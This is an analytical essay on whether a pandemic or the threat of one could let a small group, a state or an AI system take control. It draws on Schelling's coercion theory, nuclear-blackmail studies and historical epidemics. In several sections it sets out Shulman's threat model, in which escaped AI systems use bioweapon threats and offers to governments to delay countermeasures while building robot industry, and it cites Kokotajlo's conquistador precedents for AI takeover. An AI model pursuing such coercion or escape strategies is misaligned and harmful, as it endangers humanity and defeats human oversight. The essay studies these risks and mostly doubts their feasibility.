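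The threat of punishment is probably the weakest part of the argument. It might deter a cautious government but would do little to stop an attacker who was confident of staying hidden or did not care about dying.

### Ten thousand people against the survivors

A very high death toll might leave so few organised rivals that even a small group could dominate them. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 people in a world of 8 billion have perfect protection, and the disease kills the same share of people everywhere else. Roughly 20 million people worldwide serve in active militaries, and the last column assumes they die at the same rate as everyone else.

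| Share killed | Survivors outside the group | Survivors per group member | Surviving soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 800 million | 80,000 | 2 million |
| 99% | 80 million | 8,000 | 200,000 |
| 99.9% | 8 million | 800 | 20,000 |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | 80 | 2,000 |

If the pandemic kills 90% of people, the group has no realistic chance of controlling the world by force. If it kills 99.99%, there are still 80 survivors for each member of the group, but the group outnumbers the surviving soldiers five to one, and those soldiers are scattered across the planet. The objection therefore has some merit, but only at death tolls close to those that would threaten the species.

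The ratio leaves out weapons, which could help either side. Shulman guesses that in the opening battles of the Iraq wars, American forces inflicted about 100 casualties for each one they suffered. If the group matched that rate against the survivors, it would lose 8,000 of its 10,000 members in defeating 800,000 people. To defeat 800 million, it would lose 8 million people, 800 times its size. Even the first result overstates the group's chances, because the American forces had aircraft, satellites and a huge industrial economy behind them.

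The survivors might also have nuclear weapons to use against the group. Britain and France each keep at least one submarine armed with nuclear missiles at sea at all times. A crew that sailed before the outbreak could stay isolated from it for months. Each British submarine carries a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. The crew would need to know whom to strike, and a submarine can't stay at sea forever, but an attacker could not assume that the disease had disarmed every nuclear power. Shulman thinks AI might eventually find hidden submarines by analysing sensor data, which would weaken this protection.

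Organisation matters as much as weapons. If a pandemic killed 90% of people, most of the 800 million survivors would be looking for food or caring for relatives, and very few would be available to fight a distant enemy. But deaths would not be spread evenly. If New Zealand had closed its borders in time, it would have 5 million people, a working government and roughly 9,000 regular military personnel. It would outnumber the group 500 to 1, even if almost everyone elsewhere were dead.

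A group of 10,000 people would also have too much territory to control. If they spread out over all the land outside Antarctica, each person would have to control about 13,500 square kilometres, an area nearly the size of Northern Ireland. They would do better to hold only a few valuable places, but then other communities could recover out of their reach, and the group would not control the world.

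If a group released a pandemic and then relied on its own population growth to catch up with the other survivors, it would probably take centuries. If the group grew by 2.2% a year, the fastest rate on record, and everyone else grew at the slower rate that Luisa Rodriguez assumes for farming societies, it would need about 360 years to catch up with the descendants of 800,000 survivors. With 800 million survivors, it would need more than 900 years.

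Small forces have sometimes conquered much larger societies by recruiting local allies, as the Spanish did in Mexico. Automation could also let a few people do the work of many. The survivor ratio is therefore a poor guide to who would win a war, but a more useful measure of how much help the group would need from allies or machines.

### Who would do the work, and who would come out ahead

A group of ten thousand people could grow food, staff a clinic and repair vehicles, but they could not run the industries that make fuel, electronics and modern weapons. At first this might not matter, because a pandemic would leave warehouses full of goods for very few people. But as fuel ran out and machines broke down, the group would lose much of its advantage over everyone else.

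A human attacker's best option is probably to recruit workers from among the survivors, since hungry people will often work for whoever has food. But keeping these workers would be difficult with so much empty land and so many abandoned supplies elsewhere. English landlords faced a similar problem after the Black Death.

An attacker that needed no human labour would escape this problem. Forethought argues that advanced AI could eventually replace the soldiers, officials and workers on whom rulers depend. But no AI system can yet power, repair and extend its own hardware without people. Until one can, killing everyone would be a poor way for an AI system to seek power because, as the research group AI Impacts points out, the system would risk destroying itself along with its supply chain.

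Somebody might still gain from the disorder, but it could easily be a general with no connection to the attacker. The attacker's one real advantage would be knowing about the pandemic in advance, which would let it store supplies and place its people where they would be most useful. Armies and governments also have supplies, however, and far more people who are used to working together. Luck would matter too, because nobody could predict which countries would keep the disease out or which leaders would survive.

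To overcome all this, an attacker would need loyal forces, a protected workforce and the ability to govern a large territory. Anyone with those resources probably has easier ways to gain power, such as a coup or political manoeuvring, that would leave more people and wealth to rule over. This suggests that the actors most able to exploit a pandemic would usually have good reasons not to start one. A reckless attempt is still possible, since leaders sometimes start wars they go on to lose.

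### When the argument would fail

A large state might need only the first of these conditions, while a small group would probably need several:

- The attacker can reliably protect enough people to run an economy and an army, and its rivals can't copy the protection in time.
- The surviving armed forces can't identify the attacker, or can't reach it.
- The attacker has workers whom the disease can't remove, such as self-sufficient AI or survivors who will stay and obey.
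- The pandemic leaves so few organised communities that the attacker can subdue them one at a time.
- The attacker can win obedience by threatening a release or offering a cure, and so does not have to conquer the survivors.

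## Using the threat of a pandemic to gain power

Someone who wants power may get more from a pathogen they keep in storage than from one that has already killed billions of people, because obeying them might prevent a release. Once the disease is spreading, obedience does nothing to stop it unless the attacker can also supply a cure.

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguishes between taking what you want and frightening someone into handing it over. Brute force works when an army uses it, but the power to hurt is "most successful when held in reserve", because people change their behaviour to avoid harm that has not happened yet. Force alone can achieve only what requires no cooperation. Ruling people requires a great deal of cooperation, so a threat suits a would-be ruler better than a massacre.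 One of Schelling's examples is Denmark, which was almost unharmed in the Second World War by European standards, although the threat of violence had made the Danes submit.

### Shulman's argument

Carl Shulman applied similar reasoning to pandemics in his 2023 interview with Patel. He was describing AI systems that have escaped human control and try to take over early, before anyone has built the robots they would need. His argument has four steps:

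1. The AI systems become able to make a biological weapon that could kill most people.
2. Governments learn of this and have to treat the systems as they would treat a nuclear power, not as they would treat a criminal or a disobedient employee.
3. Governments could still destroy the data centres where the systems run, but they hesitate, because the systems might respond by killing most of their citizens.
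4. The systems use the delay to build robots and industry that can survive without people.

The systems would first demand only that governments leave them alone, perhaps in return for a promise to treat humanity well. Shulman acknowledges that this alone would not give the systems control of the world, but he thinks it would hold off many of the countermeasures governments might otherwise take. The takeover itself would depend on what the systems built in the meantime.

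A human actor could also use the threat of a pandemic to keep others from interfering, but it would gain much only if it could use that time to become more powerful. A large state could expand its army. A cult that persuaded the police to stay away for five years probably wouldn't become much more powerful.

Shulman expects the AI systems to combine threats with offers. They might promise advanced technology to a country that lags in AI, in exchange for workers and infrastructure, and point out that if it refuses, another government may accept. Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to help AI systems build robot armies. Shulman replied that one might hope so, but that the systems would have plenty of arguments. He thinks distrust between the great powers could make such a deal tempting.

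### What a threat needs

On Schelling's account, the target of a threat has to believe that the actor can do the harm and that it will do so if the target refuses. The target also has to expect obedience to be safer than resistance. A simple calculation shows how these conditions fit together. Let *H* be the harm that a pandemic would do to the target and *Y* the harm of yielding. Let *p* be the chance of a release if the target refuses, and *q* the chance of a release even if it yields. On average, refusing costs *p* × *H* and yielding costs *Y* + *q* × *H*, so yielding is the better choice only if

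(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *Y*

Here are some invented figures, with *H* set at 100 and *Y* at 30:

| What the target believes | *p* | *q* | (*p* − *q*) × *H* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actor means both its threat and its promise | 50% | 10% | 40 | Yield |
| The threat is probably a bluff | 20% | 10% | 10 | Refuse |
| The actor may well release the pathogen anyway | 50% | 40% | 10 | Refuse |

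People often overlook the promise. Schelling writes that the prospect of certain death may stun a victim, "but it gives him no choice".

Releasing a contagious disease would endanger whoever released it, which makes the threat hard, but not impossible, to believe. In the chapter *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling points out that pedestrians stop lorries by walking in front of them, although a collision would hurt the pedestrian far more than the driver. He also cites a chemist in Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent* who walks safely past the London police because he carries explosives and they believe he would blow himself up. The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* reject the common idea that a threat is credible only if carrying it out would hurt the target more than the person who made it.

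The police leave Conrad's chemist alone, but it is hard to imagine them taking orders from him. A group that seems willing to die can make a believable threat, but its victims have little reason to believe it will hold back if they obey. A cautious government can promise restraint more convincingly, but few people would expect it to risk its own population over a demand it could drop. Shulman thinks mutual destruction might do little to deter hostile AI systems, because they might not care about losing some copies of themselves if others survived with the means to rebuild. That would make their threats more believable, but it wouldn't give anyone more reason to trust their promises of restraint.

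The actor must also still be able to retaliate after being attacked. If soldiers could seize the pathogen in a single raid, a government's best response would be to carry out that raid. Nuclear deterrence has the same requirement. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) says that a state needs weapons that can survive an attack and still do unacceptable damage.

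A pandemic threat is weaker still against many governments at once, because a contagious disease, unlike bombing, can't be confined to the countries that refuse. Suppose that nine nuclear-armed states all have to hold back, and that each has an independent 90% chance of doing so. The chance that all nine do is only 39%. In practice they would consult one another, and the frightened ones might restrain the rest. But no government could make itself safe by obeying on its own, so each would have less reason to obey.

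### Sparing those who submit

Shulman's second case avoids that weakness. Here the actor has released a disease and gives the countermeasure only to those who surrender. Other people can see that those who surrender live and those who resist die. Shulman thinks many people might then surrender themselves or their states.

In Schelling's terms, this threat is much better designed, because the harm now depends on what each person or country does. He compares such coercion to a police hold that hurts only while the prisoner resists, so the prisoner walks to jail himself. The actor also no longer has to persuade anyone that it would start a pandemic, because the disease is already killing people. The victims have what Schelling calls the "last clear chance" to avoid the worst, and the survival of those who surrendered earlier is evidence that the actor keeps its promises.

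The actor could also bargain with citizens instead of their governments. Schelling notes that German bombs might have panicked Londoners in 1940, but that fear of a few casualties was never going to coerce Churchill. A government might refuse the actor's demands during a pandemic while its soldiers and officials surrendered one family at a time in exchange for the cure. Everyone might be better off if they all refused, but each family would be safer accepting, and each one that did would weaken those still refusing.

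However, by releasing the pathogen, the actor has given up the advantage of holding it in reserve. It can't undo the release, and the countermeasure might stop working as the pathogen changes. It needs loyal people or machines to get the countermeasure to millions of patients while transport and government are breaking down. States with little left to lose might attack to seize the supply. Scientists who obtained some of it might learn to make their own, which would quickly end the actor's hold over everyone.

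Even if nobody copied the countermeasure, people might not keep obeying the actor that supplied it. Once a vaccine has given them permanent protection, they no longer need the supplier. To keep power, the actor would have to disarm its rivals while they still obeyed, and build a force it could rely on afterwards.

### Why governments might refuse

Patel raised a strong objection with Shulman, asking whether governments wouldn't realise that they should let most of their population die rather than lose power to AI completely. In the calculation above, this means that *Y* is larger than *H*, so no threat can work, because *p* − *q* can never be more than 1. The objection also fits Greaves's definition of existential catastrophe, which depends on how much of humanity's future is lost, not on the death toll.

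Shulman replied that governments would not know that yielding meant permanent defeat. They would be choosing between certain death now and a future in which they might catch up or the AI systems might keep their promises. Suppose the pandemic counts as 100 and permanent loss of control is twice as bad, at 200. If yielding has a 30% chance of leading to permanent loss of control, *Y* is 60. A target that expects a 90% chance of release if it refuses and 10% if it yields would then yield, because yielding reduces the expected harm from the pandemic by 80, which is more than 60. If the chance of permanent loss is 50%, *Y* is 100 and the target should refuse.

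Shulman and Patel therefore differ mainly over how clearly governments would foresee what would happen. A government that could watch hostile AI systems building robot factories would have good reason to expect the worst, which supports Patel's view. But its leaders would also be deciding whether they and their families lived, and Shulman adds that AI systems might threaten leaders individually. His argument requires only that governments hesitate for long enough, even if they don't yield permanently.

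Yielding once could also invite further demands. If refusing would cause 50 units of harm and the actor makes ten demands that would each cause 10, every concession looks worthwhile by itself, but together they cause 100. In Shulman's scenario the actor also grows stronger with time, so governments that expect to resist eventually should do so early. But this kind of extortion has limits. An actor that keeps making demands destroys the belief that obedience brings safety, which is why Schelling says victims may need assurance about what the threatener does *not* want. Governments could also use the delay to search for the pathogen and develop treatments.

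Proving the capability could also weaken the threat. A state can test a nuclear bomb in a desert without giving its rivals any defence against it, but someone who proves that they have a dangerous pathogen may give scientists something to study that could help them develop defences. Without proof, the threat looks like a hoax. Governments could not give in to every unproven claim, because they would soon receive many more.

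This objection is strong when the threat comes from an unknown group, but weaker when it comes from a powerful state or a very advanced AI system, whose abilities governments might accept without a demonstration. Knowing about a threat also doesn't guarantee protection against it. During COVID-19, many countries were still waiting for vaccines long after scientists had developed them. Better preparedness would reduce *H* and so weaken the threat, whether or not anyone had identified the pathogen.

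### What nuclear blackmail has achieved

Nobody is known to have tried to rule the world by threatening a pandemic, so the nearest evidence comes from nuclear weapons. In *Standoffs* (2017), the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which states demanded a change from another state and threatened to use force. Some episodes involved several challengers, which made 242 pairs of challenger and target. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger used no force.

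| Who made the threat | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| States with nuclear weapons | 20% |
| States without nuclear weapons | 32% |
| States with nuclear weapons, against targets without them | 16% |
| All other cases | 33% |

Only ten threats by nuclear-armed states succeeded. After adjusting for the stakes, conventional military strength and other differences, Sechser and Fuhrmann estimated that threats succeeded 29% of the time for states with nuclear weapons and 41% for states without them, a gap that could be due to chance. The evidence therefore gives no sign that nuclear weapons make threats more effective, though it doesn't show that they make threats less effective. American threats did not free the crew of the USS *Pueblo*, captured by North Korea in 1968, or the embassy hostages taken in Tehran in 1979, even though North Korea and Iran would have lost little by releasing them.

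Sechser and Fuhrmann explain this partly by the limits of nuclear weapons, which can destroy a disputed city but are not much help in capturing it intact. Using them would also do enormous diplomatic and economic damage to the challenger, which seldom has enough at stake in a dispute to accept that. The evidence counts against the alternative explanation that nuclear-armed states take on harder cases. Only 51% of their demands concerned territory or leadership, the issues that states usually care about most, compared with 72% for other challengers.

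Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, argues that a state with more nuclear weapons than its opponent is more likely to win a crisis, because it expects to suffer less in a nuclear war and can therefore run a greater risk of one. Using a different set of historical data, he found that states with a nuclear advantage won crises more often.

The two sides have attacked each other's data. Sechser and Fuhrmann say that about 85% of the crises in the collection Kroenig used contain no coercive threat. The collection treats the 1964 hostage crisis in the Congo as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although the United States made no threat against the Soviet Union. They also complain that many studies count the 1991 Gulf War as a success for the American side, even though it had to fight because Iraq rejected its ultimatum.

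In an online exchange, Kroenig (2013) replied that Sechser's data produce "bizarre" results. He said that almost nothing predicts whether a threat succeeds, and that some versions of the analysis suggest weaker states do better. He also accused the pair of ignoring decades of work on how states make nuclear threats believable by deliberately running risks. One reader suggested that weak states might do well because they avoid confrontations they expect to lose, but Kroenig rejected this, citing the pair's own checks.

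The reader's suggestion points to a deeper problem with success rates. A state that becomes stronger may ask for more. If it used to demand one province and now demands two, it may succeed just as often while gaining twice as much. A contributor to the blog Duck of Minerva agrees with Sechser and Fuhrmann that bargaining theory can explain why conventional strength has so little visible effect. But the contributor argues that they overlook how the same process could hide a nuclear advantage in their own findings.

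Neither side's statistics isolate explicit nuclear threats. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) found only ten cases since 1945 in which a state demanded a change and openly or tacitly threatened to use a nuclear weapon. It judged three to be plausible successes: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969. With so few cases, the underlying success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

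Alexander Downes and Charles Glaser also argue that a secret weapon might give more leverage than a familiar one. If everyone knows about an arsenal, states take it into account before they enter a dispute, and those that fear it most stay out. The remaining opponents are hard to frighten. A surprise nuclear threat can catch a target that would have stayed out if it had known about the weapon. They keep this distinction in the later journal version, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*. A newly revealed pathogen would probably also be a surprise, but the main historical example is weak evidence that threatening to release one would work. Japan surrendered after the United States had already destroyed two of its cities, and it was losing the war anyway.

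### Where the comparison breaks

The states in these studies usually made limited demands, such as the return of a captured ship or an end to support for rebels. Most also had conventional forces they could use if a threat failed. An actor trying to take over the world might have everything at stake and no other way to succeed, which would make its threat more believable. But it would also be demanding far more, and a country that won't return a ship's crew to a nuclear power is unlikely to surrender its government to someone with a pathogen.

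A government can threaten to use one nuclear weapon against one target, but someone with a pandemic pathogen has no such limited option. This matters because a threat can fail if it is too large for the demand. Schelling gives the example of tanks facing a riot, where the crowd may doubt that the crew would do anything so drastic. Kroenig's reasoning would suggest that an actor with protection its rivals lacked has an advantage, since it has less to lose, but only if it trusts that protection without a real test.

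The most important difference for Shulman's argument is what the actor demands. Sechser and Fuhrmann studied threats meant to make a state change something, and researchers generally find this harder than deterring a state from acting. Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that nuclear threats made in self-defence can be credible and persuasive. *Threading the Needle* (2025), an article on nuclear crises, similarly finds that nuclear superiority helps states with weak conventional forces when a rival tries to coerce them.

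The AI systems in Shulman's scenario begin by asking governments not to attack, which is much closer to deterrence. The poor record of nuclear blackmail is therefore good evidence that an actor would fail if it ordered governments to surrender, but much weaker evidence that it would fail if it only wanted them to stay away while it built strength.

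## How epidemics have helped conquerors and rulers

History has no clear case of anyone seizing power by threatening a pandemic, but many people have gained power during an epidemic, though few of them had started it on purpose. The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru are the hardest cases to reconcile with the view that a pandemic seldom gives anyone control. In each, a few hundred men brought down an empire of millions that Old World diseases had struck or were about to strike.

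### Mexico

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, a few cannon and more than a dozen horses. The Aztecs ruled several million people from Tenochtitlan, a city on an island in a lake. On the way there Cortés fought and then allied with the Tlaxcalans, whose state had held out against the Aztecs for decades. He entered the capital in November, took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and tried to rule through him.

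Smallpox arrived in 1520 with a second Spanish expedition, which the governor of Cuba had sent under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés. Cortés defeated Narváez, recruited most of his men and returned to the Aztec capital, which was turning against the Spaniards. That summer the Aztecs drove them out, killing hundreds. The epidemic reached the city a few months later and killed Moctezuma's successor, Cuitláhuac, and a large but unknown share of the inhabitants.

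Cortés began his final attack on Tenochtitlan in May 1521. He had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders, according to Kokotajlo's essay for AI Impacts, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). The city fell in August after a long siege.

Cortés defeated the Aztecs only after a smallpox epidemic and with a vastly larger army of allies. He was already holding their emperor captive when smallpox arrived, which counts against the idea that the disease had emptied the empire before he attacked. The Aztecs had beaten him by July 1520, so Spanish weapons and cunning were not enough on their own.

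Smallpox killed Cortés's allies too, including one of Tlaxcala's main rulers, but it still helped him politically. Rulers died in many towns, and some communities asked him to choose successors, so he could install people who owed him their position.

Historians disagree about how much the disease helped the Spaniards. Alfred Crosby's *The Columbian Exchange* (1972) helped persuade many of them that germs did more than soldiers to defeat the peoples of the Americas, and Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) brought a similar view to a wider public. Ross Hassig puts more weight on local politics and treats the war largely as a struggle between Mexican states, in which the Tlaxcalans and others used the Spaniards for their own ends. In 1993 Francis Brooks argued that chroniclers had greatly exaggerated the epidemic of 1520. Robert McCaa replied two years later that Spanish and Aztec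 accounts both describe a catastrophe.

The surviving accounts are also biased. *The Aztec Empire*, an undergraduate paper by Gardiner, points out that the Spaniards' letters and memoirs recast exploitation as a just war. Men who wanted rewards from their king also had little reason to dwell on how much of the fighting their allies had done.

### Peru

Disease probably reached Peru before the Spanish invaders did. The Inca emperor Huayna Capac died in the 1520s, apparently in an epidemic that also killed his chosen heir. Many historians think the disease was smallpox that had spread overland from Spanish settlements, but McCaa and two colleagues argued in 2004 that the evidence for smallpox is weak. After the emperor's death, two of his sons, Huáscar and Atahualpa, fought a civil war for the throne.

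Atahualpa had just won the Inca civil war when Francisco Pizarro arrived in 1532 with 168 men. Pizarro invited him to a meeting, ambushed his mostly unarmed escort and took him prisoner. The emperor's army was nearby but did not attack, perhaps because its commanders feared for his life. Pizarro gave orders through him for months, then had him killed and marched on the capital, Cusco, with help from Inca nobles on the losing side of the civil war and peoples whom the Incas had conquered within living memory.

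The Spaniards captured the emperor in one afternoon but took forty years to control the country. Manco Inca, whom they had installed as a puppet ruler, rebelled in 1536, besieged Cusco and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements. The Spaniards also fought one another. The last independent Inca state fell in 1572.

If an epidemic did cause the succession crisis, Peru is a better example than Mexico of disease opening the way for a conqueror who had not planned it. But the crisis may have happened without an epidemic, since emperors also die of old age and accidents, and the Incas had fought over the succession before.

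### Kokotajlo's three precedents

Kokotajlo sees a general pattern in these conquests. He argues that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world quickly, even if it starts with a minuscule share of the world's resources, knows little about its opponents and has only a modest advantage in technology and strategy. His purpose is to show that an AI system might not need overwhelming power to take over. (Carl Shulman has also used the conquistadors as an example.)

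Kokotajlo's third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who helped plan and then led Portugal's attempt to control trade in the Indian Ocean by seizing its main ports. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannon. No epidemic helped him, so his case is Kokotajlo's best evidence that disease was not essential to the European conquests. But Afonso wanted ports, not whole empires, and in 1513 he failed to take Aden, which guarded the entrance to the Red Sea. The great powers of the Indian interior barely noticed him, so his success is a weak precedent for ruling a continent.

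Kokotajlo explains all three by technology together with what he calls strategic and diplomatic cunning. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. The Spaniards had experience of this kind of conquest, while the people they attacked had never met an enemy who behaved like the Spaniards. Some of his readers think he underrates the weapons, especially cavalry, which the Aztecs and Incas had no time to learn to fight.

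The main objection concerned disease, and the dispute was over how much strength a society loses when most of its people die. Kokotajlo assumed that a society that loses 90% of its people keeps roughly a tenth of its strength. On that assumption, conquering a region 10,000 times the force's size after such an epidemic would be equivalent to conquering one 1,000 times its size without an epidemic, which is still remarkable. His critic thought that such a loss would destroy the chain of command and leave hardly any society at all. If strength fell by 99.9%, the effective ratio would be only ten to one, and victory would need no special explanation.

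Neither side can settle this by citing Mexico, because the population had not fallen by 90% when Tenochtitlan surrendered. Losses on that scale, if they happened, took most of a century. Ord writes in *To understand pandemics, it is important to consider history’s worst-case scenarios* that more than 90% of the people of the Americas may have died in the hundred years after 1492. Ord adds that the number could be much lower, and that deaths from disease are very hard to separate from deaths from war and occupation.

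Kokotajlo seems right about the battle for the capital, where the Spaniards and their allies had to defeat a huge army. The critic's argument is stronger for the period after the battle. The Spaniards broke their treaties with the allies who had won the war for them, and Kokotajlo allows that disease may have helped them get away with it. Later epidemics also left fewer people to resist European settlers. Disease may therefore have helped the Spaniards much more in keeping power than in taking it.

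Kokotajlo is not a historian, and he wrote the essay after reading little more than encyclopaedia articles. He briefly added a warning that his conclusion might apply only in times of chaos and disruption, then withdrew it after reading three history books. In a talk published as *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that his overall opinion had not changed.

### How the invaders were protected

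The Spaniards were better protected against smallpox than the people of the Americas. Most adults in Spain had survived the disease as children, which made them immune for life. Hardly anyone in the Americas had ever been exposed to it.

With this protection, the Spaniards avoided two problems that an attacker with a secret vaccine would face. They did not have to wonder whether it would work, because those who had survived smallpox had already tested it. Their enemies could not copy it in time, because nobody in the Americas knew how to make people immune without the full danger of the disease.

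But this protection covered only about 1% of the army that took Tenochtitlan, and the rest were as vulnerable as the defenders. The Spanish leaders and soldiers stayed alive while those around them were dying, so they could keep bargaining and giving orders. Spain was an ocean away, and ships kept bringing men, horses and gunpowder from places the epidemic was not disrupting.

Disease can also defeat an invader when the defenders are better protected against it. In 1802 Napoleon sent an army to Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, to restore French control over a population that had freed itself from slavery. Many local people had some immunity to yellow fever, while soldiers newly arrived from Europe had none. Toussaint Louverture, who led the resistance, told one of his generals to hold out until the rainy season, which he expected to rid them of their enemies. Yellow fever killed tens of thousands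 of French troops, and Haiti declared independence in 1804. In much of tropical Africa, malaria and yellow fever kept European armies near the coast until the nineteenth century.

### Plagues that struck both sides

The Black Death killed far more people than the wars in Mexico and Peru, but nobody used it to conquer the world. It struck both Europe and the Middle East, and by Ord's figures it killed about one in three people in Egypt and Syria. England could not exploit France's losses because its own soldiers and taxpayers were dying too. Survivors did better economically in some places, but no government gained a decisive lead over the rest.

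Epidemics may also have contributed to smaller shifts in power. In 1354 the Ottomans, then a minor Turkish state, gained their first lasting foothold in Europe at Gallipoli, just after an earthquake wrecked its walls. Some historians think the plague had also helped them by hurting the crowded Byzantine ports more than their own partly nomadic people. If so, the Ottomans benefited from an epidemic they had not caused, but they still took another century to capture Constantinople.

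The Justinianic plague may have contributed to the Arab conquests, which began in the 630s, destroyed the Persian Empire and took Syria and Egypt from the Romans. The plague reached the Mediterranean in 541, when the emperor Justinian was trying to recover the lost western half of the Roman Empire, and it kept returning until about 750. According to work that *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* summarises, the plague made the conquests possible because a shortage of workers reduced harvests and tax revenue, which led to a military crisis.

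That account depends partly on a very high death toll. *Modeling the Justinianic Plague* reports high-end estimates of 15 million to 100 million deaths, a range too wide to inspire much confidence. In *The Justinianic Plague*, Mordechai, Eisenberg and colleagues (2019) challenged the usual view that a quarter to half of the Mediterranean population died. They argued that it relied on a small number of texts, and that papyri, coins, inscriptions and ancient pollen show no sign of such a collapse. A related article, *Plague, paleogenetics, and the boundaries of the discipline of history*, adds that Justinian's building programme and even his military campaigns continued. His armies completed the conquest of Italy in the decade after the first outbreak, though the Lombards soon took much of it.

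The historian Peter Sarris replied in 2021 that the sceptics had misread the evidence. Justinian issued emergency laws to support bankers in 542 and to hold down wages in 544, and his mints produced lighter gold coins, the first such reduction since the fourth century. Sarris also rejects counting how often ancient writers mention plague, because they wrote about different subjects. He argues that a state can be resilient and still suffer badly, according to the University of Cambridge's account of his work.

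Sarris makes a good case that the plague did serious damage, but this doesn't establish that it caused the Arab conquests. The invasions began more than ninety years after the first outbreak, and in between, Rome and Persia were still strong enough to fight each other from 602 to 628. The University of Warsaw attributes the weakness of both partly to that war. It also reports archaeological research by Haggai Olshanetsky and Lev Cosijns that challenges the claim that plague and a colder climate caused the crisis.

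The plague could have favoured the Arabs only if it hurt them less than it hurt their enemies. Some writers think it largely spared Arabia at first. Cole (2025), in *Scientists Prove Justinian’s Plague, which Continued through the Rise of Islam*, mentions a rock inscription that records an outbreak in Medina. But the inscription dates from about a century after the conquests began, so it doesn't show how badly Arabia had suffered before them.

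Plague struck the conquerors soon after they reached Syria. In 638–639 it killed thousands of their soldiers, their commander and the man who replaced him, but it didn't stop the conquest. The deaths helped Mu'awiya become the next governor of Syria, which he used as a base to become caliph in 661 and found the Umayyad dynasty.

### Rulers who were already in power

Governments can also gain from an epidemic at home, by claiming emergency powers and keeping them. During COVID-19, researchers had an unusual chance to observe this in many countries at once.

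The V-Dem Institute, which measures democracy around the world, tracked 144 countries from March 2020 to June 2021. It looked for seven kinds of violation, including discrimination, abusive enforcement, limits on parliament and restrictions on the media. In *Pandemic Backsliding*, Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues (2021) combined these into one index and sorted the countries by severity.

| Period | No violations | Minor | Moderate | Major |
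|---|---|---|---|---|
| March–June 2020 | 17 | 31 | 59 | 37 |
| April–June 2021 | 34 | 49 | 42 | 19 |
| Worst level in the whole period | 13 | 30 | 57 | 44 |

At some point 101 of the 144 countries committed moderate or major violations, and 35 of those were democracies. The most common problem was limits on the media, which were major in 98 countries. Far fewer countries, 39, placed moderate or major limits on parliament. The number of major violators roughly halved within a year. Lührmann (2020) had rated 48 countries at high risk of democratic decline, but Kolvani and colleagues concluded that the worst fears had not come true.

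These counts don't measure how many violations the pandemic caused. *Pandemic power grab* (2022) distinguishes democratic decay during the pandemic from decay due to it, and finds that most of the decay in Europe continued trends from before 2019. Scores for liberal democracy barely changed between 2018 and 2021, and twelve European countries improved. Governments that had already censored the media were the most likely to restrict them during the pandemic. The clearest new opportunity for leaders was rushed emergency spending, which let them reward their supporters with contracts.

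In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele defied three court rulings against arbitrary arrests under his COVID-19 rules, and in May 2021 his allies in parliament removed the judges responsible. The pandemic gave him new opportunities, but he had already shown his ambition in February 2020, when he marched soldiers into parliament before the country had a confirmed case. Courts elsewhere had more success. In Malawi they blocked a national lockdown because the president had bypassed parliament, and in Lesotho they overturned the prime minister's suspension of parliament.

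A formal state of emergency was a poor guide to abuse. *A Tale of Two Years* (Hirakawa, 2022) reports that 59% of 166 countries used some kind of emergency provision, but that most of the countries with a significant decline in civil liberties had not used one. Authoritarian governments could impose harsh restrictions without declaring an emergency.

Most of the formal powers did not last. The number of active states of emergency fell from a peak of 93 in March 2020 to an average of 51 after July 2020, according to International IDEA's *Pandemic states of emergency* (2022). But many measures still had no time limit when V-Dem's data ended, and International IDEA warned that laws against pandemic misinformation in countries such as Russia and Turkey could be used against dissent for years. Governments can also find a new justification for emergency powers. Hungary's parliament let Viktor Orbán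 rule by decree without a time limit in March 2020 and withdrew that power in June. His government later declared further emergencies, and in May 2022 it replaced the last pandemic emergency with one based on the war in Ukraine.

Older states of emergency have lasted much longer. Good Authority's *Will governments use pandemic emergency orders to expand their powers indefinitely* cites Algeria, where one lasted 19 years, and Egypt, where one lasted from 1981 to 2012. Neither began with a disease. Both eventually ended, so even three decades of emergency rule was far from permanent control.

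A pandemic can also weaken rulers. Voters removed the governing parties of the Czech Republic in 2021 and Slovenia in 2022. *The Impact of Covid-19 on the Electoral Arena and Regime Change* (Chan and Kukovič, 2025) notes that the crisis also exposed weaknesses in autocracies. COVID-19 killed about 0.2% of humanity. A far deadlier disease might frighten people into accepting much harsher rule, but it would also kill or scare away the police and officials who enforced it.

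### Conditions that recur

The table compares the cases on the three conditions that seem to matter most.

| Case | Who suffered more from disease | Organised force in place | Allies and divisions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 1519–21 | Local people on both sides | Small Spanish force, huge allied army | Many subjects and rivals opposed the Aztecs | Conquest |
| Peru, 1532–72 | The Incas | Small Spanish force | Civil war had just ended | Conquest after forty years |
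| Indian Ocean, 1506–15 | No important epidemic | Portuguese fleet | Local rivalries | Control of several ports |
| Europe, from 1347 | No side by a wide margin | Many rival armies | Many divisions | No dominant power |
| Arab conquests, from the 630s | Disputed | Newly united Arab armies | Rome and Persia exhausted by war | A vast empire |
| Saint-Domingue, 1802–03 | The invaders | Armies on both sides | Divisions on both sides | Invasion failed |

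The successful conquerors all had an organised force and divided opponents, and the Spaniards could not have won without allies. Conquerors have also won under similar conditions without an epidemic. In 1757 Robert Clive's few thousand troops defeated a far larger army in Bengal after he had secretly won over one of its commanders. A disease that harms one side more than the other seems to help someone already well placed to win, more than it makes up for the lack of these other conditions. During COVID-19, too, the leaders who gained most already controlled a government.

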